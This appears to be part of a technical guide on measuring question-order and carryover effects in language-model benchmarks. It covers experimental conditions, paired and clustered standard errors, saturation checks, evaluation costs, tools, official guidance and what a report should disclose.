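For multi-turn conversations, the evaluator must also choose between a replayed history, in which every model receives the same saved transcript, and a self-generated history, in which each model writes its own earlier turns. With a replayed history, the evaluator can change one word and measure its effect, but the transcript may contain answers that a particular model would almost never give. A self-generated history is more realistic, but the models reach the final question after different conversations, so a gap in their scores reflects both their skill at the last step and everything they did before it. That combined measure is useful to a company choosing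 between two products, but not to a researcher studying carryover.

A compromise is to let each model write its own history once, then to save that history and replay it with a single change, as Li and colleagues did when they replaced replies with "Acknowledged". The replay should keep the turns separate. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* warns against pasting an earlier exchange into one user message, because this changes the roles and formatting in the model's input, which changes the probabilities of its answers.

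### Four conditions that separate the causes

When an earlier question changes a later answer, the cause could be the question, the content of the earlier answer, or the fact that the model gave that answer itself. Four conditions can separate these causes. The figures below are invented and use the earlier example, in which a model is asked whether 391 is odd and then whether it is prime. Each condition has 10,000 runs, so chance has very little effect on the results.

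| Condition | What comes before the target question | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Nothing | 40% |
| Question only | The earlier question, with a note that it needs no answer | 36% |
| Someone else's answer | The earlier question and another respondent's Yes | 30% |
| Own answer | The earlier question and the model's own Yes | 20% |

Each cause corresponds to a difference between two conditions:

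| Comparison | What it isolates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Question only minus alone | Reading the earlier question | −4 points |
| Someone else's answer minus question only | The content of the answer | −6 points |
| Own answer minus someone else's answer | Having given the answer itself | −10 points |
| Own answer minus alone | All carryover together | −20 points |

The breakdown helps evaluators choose a remedy. Here, hiding the model's answer would recover most of the loss. If reading the earlier question had caused 16 of the 20 points of loss, hiding the answer would help little, and the evaluator would need to use a fresh context.

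The comparison works only if the answer is the same in both conditions that contain one. The evaluator should run the own-answer condition first and copy each answer, including any No, into the matching run of the someone-else condition. The note in the question-only condition adds words, so the other conditions should contain a sentence of similar length.

The last step still has one confound, because it changes both the source of the answer and its location. The model's own answer appears in the model's turn, while the other respondent's answer appears in the user's message. Adding a version that puts "You answered Yes" in the user's message would separate these two changes.

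Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, provide evidence that a model's commitment to an answer depends on whom the answer is attributed to. They asked eight models to rate 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then told each model that a position it had not preferred was the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. They counted the model as committed if it then gave that position a higher probability than its original favorite. GPT-4o committed in 91% of cases when the position was attributed to itself, 44% when it was attributed to the user and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. The gap between the model's own position and another AI's was 31 to 74 percentage points in the three older models and 5 to 27 in the five newer ones.

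These figures measure the effect of attribution alone, because the models had never given the planted answers. The result also depends on who else the answer is attributed to. Qwen-2.5 committed 100% of the time when the position was attributed to itself or to the user, but 61% of the time when it was attributed to another AI. An evaluator who attributes the answer to the user may therefore also be measuring sycophancy.

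Small differences in a cue's wording can also change how often a model commits. In a follow-up on 20 dilemmas, Wang and Koch found that GPT-4o committed in 80.6% of cases when the cue contained both "Note that" and "your", in 24.2% with only "your", and in 13.3% with only "Note that". If only one of two conditions contains "Note that", part of the difference between their results may come from that phrase.

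### Working out the uncertainty

Suppose that an evaluator gives a model 500 items, each once in a fresh context and once in a sequence with other items.

| | Correct in sequence | Wrong in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in a fresh context | 350 | 40 |
| Wrong in a fresh context | 15 | 95 |

The model scores 78% in fresh contexts and 73% in sequence. The results differ on 55 of the 500 items, with 40 correct only in fresh contexts and 15 correct only in sequence. These items account for the entire 5-point difference, since (40 − 15) / 500 = 0.05.

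Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the difference on each item. Here that difference is +1 for 40 items, −1 for 15 and 0 for the rest. The mean of the squared differences is 55/500 = 0.11, and subtracting the square of the mean difference, 0.05² = 0.0025, leaves a variance of 0.1075. The standard error is √(0.1075 / 500), or about 1.5 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 8 points.

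If the evaluator treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of items, the standard error would be 2.7 points and the interval would run from about −0.3 to 10.3, so the same data would seem consistent with no order effect. Pairing the scores by item helps because an item that is hard in one condition is usually hard in the other, so its difficulty cancels out.

Some of the 55 changes are probably noise, and repeating the fresh-context condition shows how many. If two fresh runs disagree on 30 items, with about 15 changing in each direction, order probably explains only part of the switching, although it still explains why more answers got worse than improved. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test of this kind, comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero.

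### Items that share a context

The standard error of 1.5 points assumes that the 500 differences are independent. They may not be if the evaluator ran the sequence as 50 conversations of ten items, because an early mistake could lower the scores on later items in the same conversation, and a good start could raise them.

If the differences within a conversation have an average correlation of ρ and each conversation contains m items, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten items and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9 and the standard error rises from 1.5 to 2.0 points. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises to 2.8 points and the 95% interval includes zero.

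The evaluator can calculate clustered standard errors, which estimate the dependence from the data instead of assuming a correlation. Miller applied them to benchmarks with several questions about the same passage, and on one reading test the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Questions in the same conversation also need to be treated as a cluster. Another method is to repeatedly draw whole clusters at random and measure how much the result varies. Armstrong did this using each of the 120 things he asked about as a cluster, because question pairs about the same thing, such as the 30 about chess, have something in common.

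If all 500 items are in one long conversation, there is only one cluster, and the evaluator can't estimate how much the score would vary between conversations. Doing so requires running more conversations, because adding items to the same one does not help.

Order adds variance to a benchmark's score. Suppose that the choice of items gives the score a standard error of 2 points, and that changing the order shifts the whole score with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one order, the total standard error is √(2² + 3²) = 3.6 points. Averaging over nine random orders reduces the order's contribution to 1 point and the total to 2.2. Running the same order nine times would average out the randomness in the model's answers but leave the order's contribution at 3 points. An evaluator who runs a benchmark several times should therefore use a different order each time.

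Repetition has diminishing returns. In an example by Miller with questions evenly spread in difficulty, answering each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, answering four times cuts it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the behavior being measured and can bias the score.

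When two models answer the same questions in the same orders, only the order effects they share cancel out of the comparison. These effects can differ between models, as in Armstrong's experiment, where the inserted answers pushed some models in opposite directions. For comparisons of more than two models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes a single statistical model that treats questions, or clusters of them, as random effects, and applies it to six language models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions in 14 subjects. An evaluator who ran several orders could add order as another random effect.

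### Screening for saturation and swapping labels

Before interpreting any shift in probabilities, an evaluator should check that the probabilities can shift, by asking each item alone and recording the probability of the top answer. Kang's pilot failed this check because the model was almost certain of nearly every answer. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* set its threshold for saturation before the experiment, so the results could not influence the threshold.

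Saturation is a problem when the evaluator wants to compare distributions of answers, but not in a test of accuracy, where a model should be certain of things it knows. To compare distributions, the evaluator can choose less clear-cut questions, or measure log-odds and make no claims about how often the answers would change.

Evaluators cannot see the output probabilities of many commercial models, so the check requires sampling the same question many times. If a model gives the same answer 20 times out of 20, the probability of a different answer could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 identical answers.

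Label swapping, in which A and B exchange meanings, doubles the number of calls. The results should include each version's score as well as the average, because the two versions sometimes led to opposite conclusions in Kang's pilot.

Faulty software can let even separate conversations affect each other. When Kang later checked the pilot on a newer software version, generating many answers in parallel distorted the outputs, but generating them one at a time did not. None of the pilot's spot-check verdicts changed when the checks were repeated one at a time. An evaluator who runs an open model can likewise rerun a small sample one answer at a time.

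### What the designs cost

The table shows how many calls each design needs for 500 items, arranged in 50 groups of ten where the design requires groups.

| Design | Calls |
|---|---|
| Ten items in each prompt | 50 |
| Fresh context for each item | 500 |
| Conversations of ten turns, in one order | 500 |
| Each item both in a fresh context and in a conversation | 1,000 |
| A first answer, then a second with the first visible and another with it hidden | 1,500 |
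| Conversations in four random orders | 2,000 |
| The four-condition experiment | 2,500 |
| Conversations in the ten orders of a balanced Latin square | 5,000 |
| Conversations in every possible order | 1.8 billion |

The four-condition experiment needs five calls per item, because the model has to answer the earlier question before it can read its own answer.

The cost of an evaluation depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of calls, and each turn of a conversation resends everything before it. If each question has 100 tokens, asking 500 questions in fresh contexts uses 50,000 input tokens for the questions. Asking them in conversations of ten uses 275,000, even without counting the model's replies. A fresh context for each question is therefore usually cheaper than a conversation, though more expensive than a batch.

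A small pilot can show whether a larger experiment is worth running, but it will detect only large effects. With 100 items instead of 500, the standard error in the worked example would be 3.3 points, so the pilot would often fail to detect a real 5-point effect.

### Evaluation tools and official guidance

Current tools are better at measuring noise than at controlling order. Inspect, the open evaluation software from UK AISI, has one setting that shuffles samples and another that repeats them. Each sample is a test item with its own conversation, so shuffling changes the order items run in but not what the model reads. To vary the order of questions within a conversation, the evaluator has to build the different orders into the samples.

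UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* sets accuracy with a standard error as the minimum to report for pass/fail tasks, and Inspect can also calculate clustered standard errors. *evalci* (2026) describes a program that adds paired and clustered comparisons to the output of two other widely used tools, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM. These statistics improve on a bare score, but if all the data come from one fixed order, the score is still biased and the error bar doesn't account for that bias.

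Official guidance has a similar gap. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices from NIST, the US standards agency, for choosing and running benchmarks and for analyzing and reporting the results. Later guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on that draft. It recommends running several trials per item, checking LLM judges against human ratings, reporting uncertainty, and keeping full logs of the model's inputs and outputs. Its main text gives no advice on question order or carryover. It also leaves out tests of agents and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, two of the areas where earlier outputs matter most. Others could at least reconstruct the order from the full logs.

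### What a report should disclose

Pollsters already have a standard for reporting question order. Since 2014, members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research's Transparency Initiative have had to publish their questions in the order they asked them, along with the answer options. The initiative has almost 100 member organizations, according to The Journalist's Resource.

A report on a language model needs more detail, because the model may write part of the questionnaire. It should give:

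- the target of the measurement, whether that is ability in isolation, an average over orders, or behavior in a particular kind of conversation;
- everything in the context when the model answered, including standing instructions, worked examples, earlier items and any thinking that remained from previous turns;
- who wrote the earlier answers, and whether the evaluator hid or changed any of them;
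- the position of the answer field, and the setting for thinking;
- every order used, how the evaluator chose it, and whether all models received the same ones;
- the score for each order or position as well as the average, with the number of items that changed in each direction;
- the share of saturated items and, where the options had labels, the share of position-locked ones;
- the number of conversations as well as the number of items, and a standard error that treats each conversation as a cluster.
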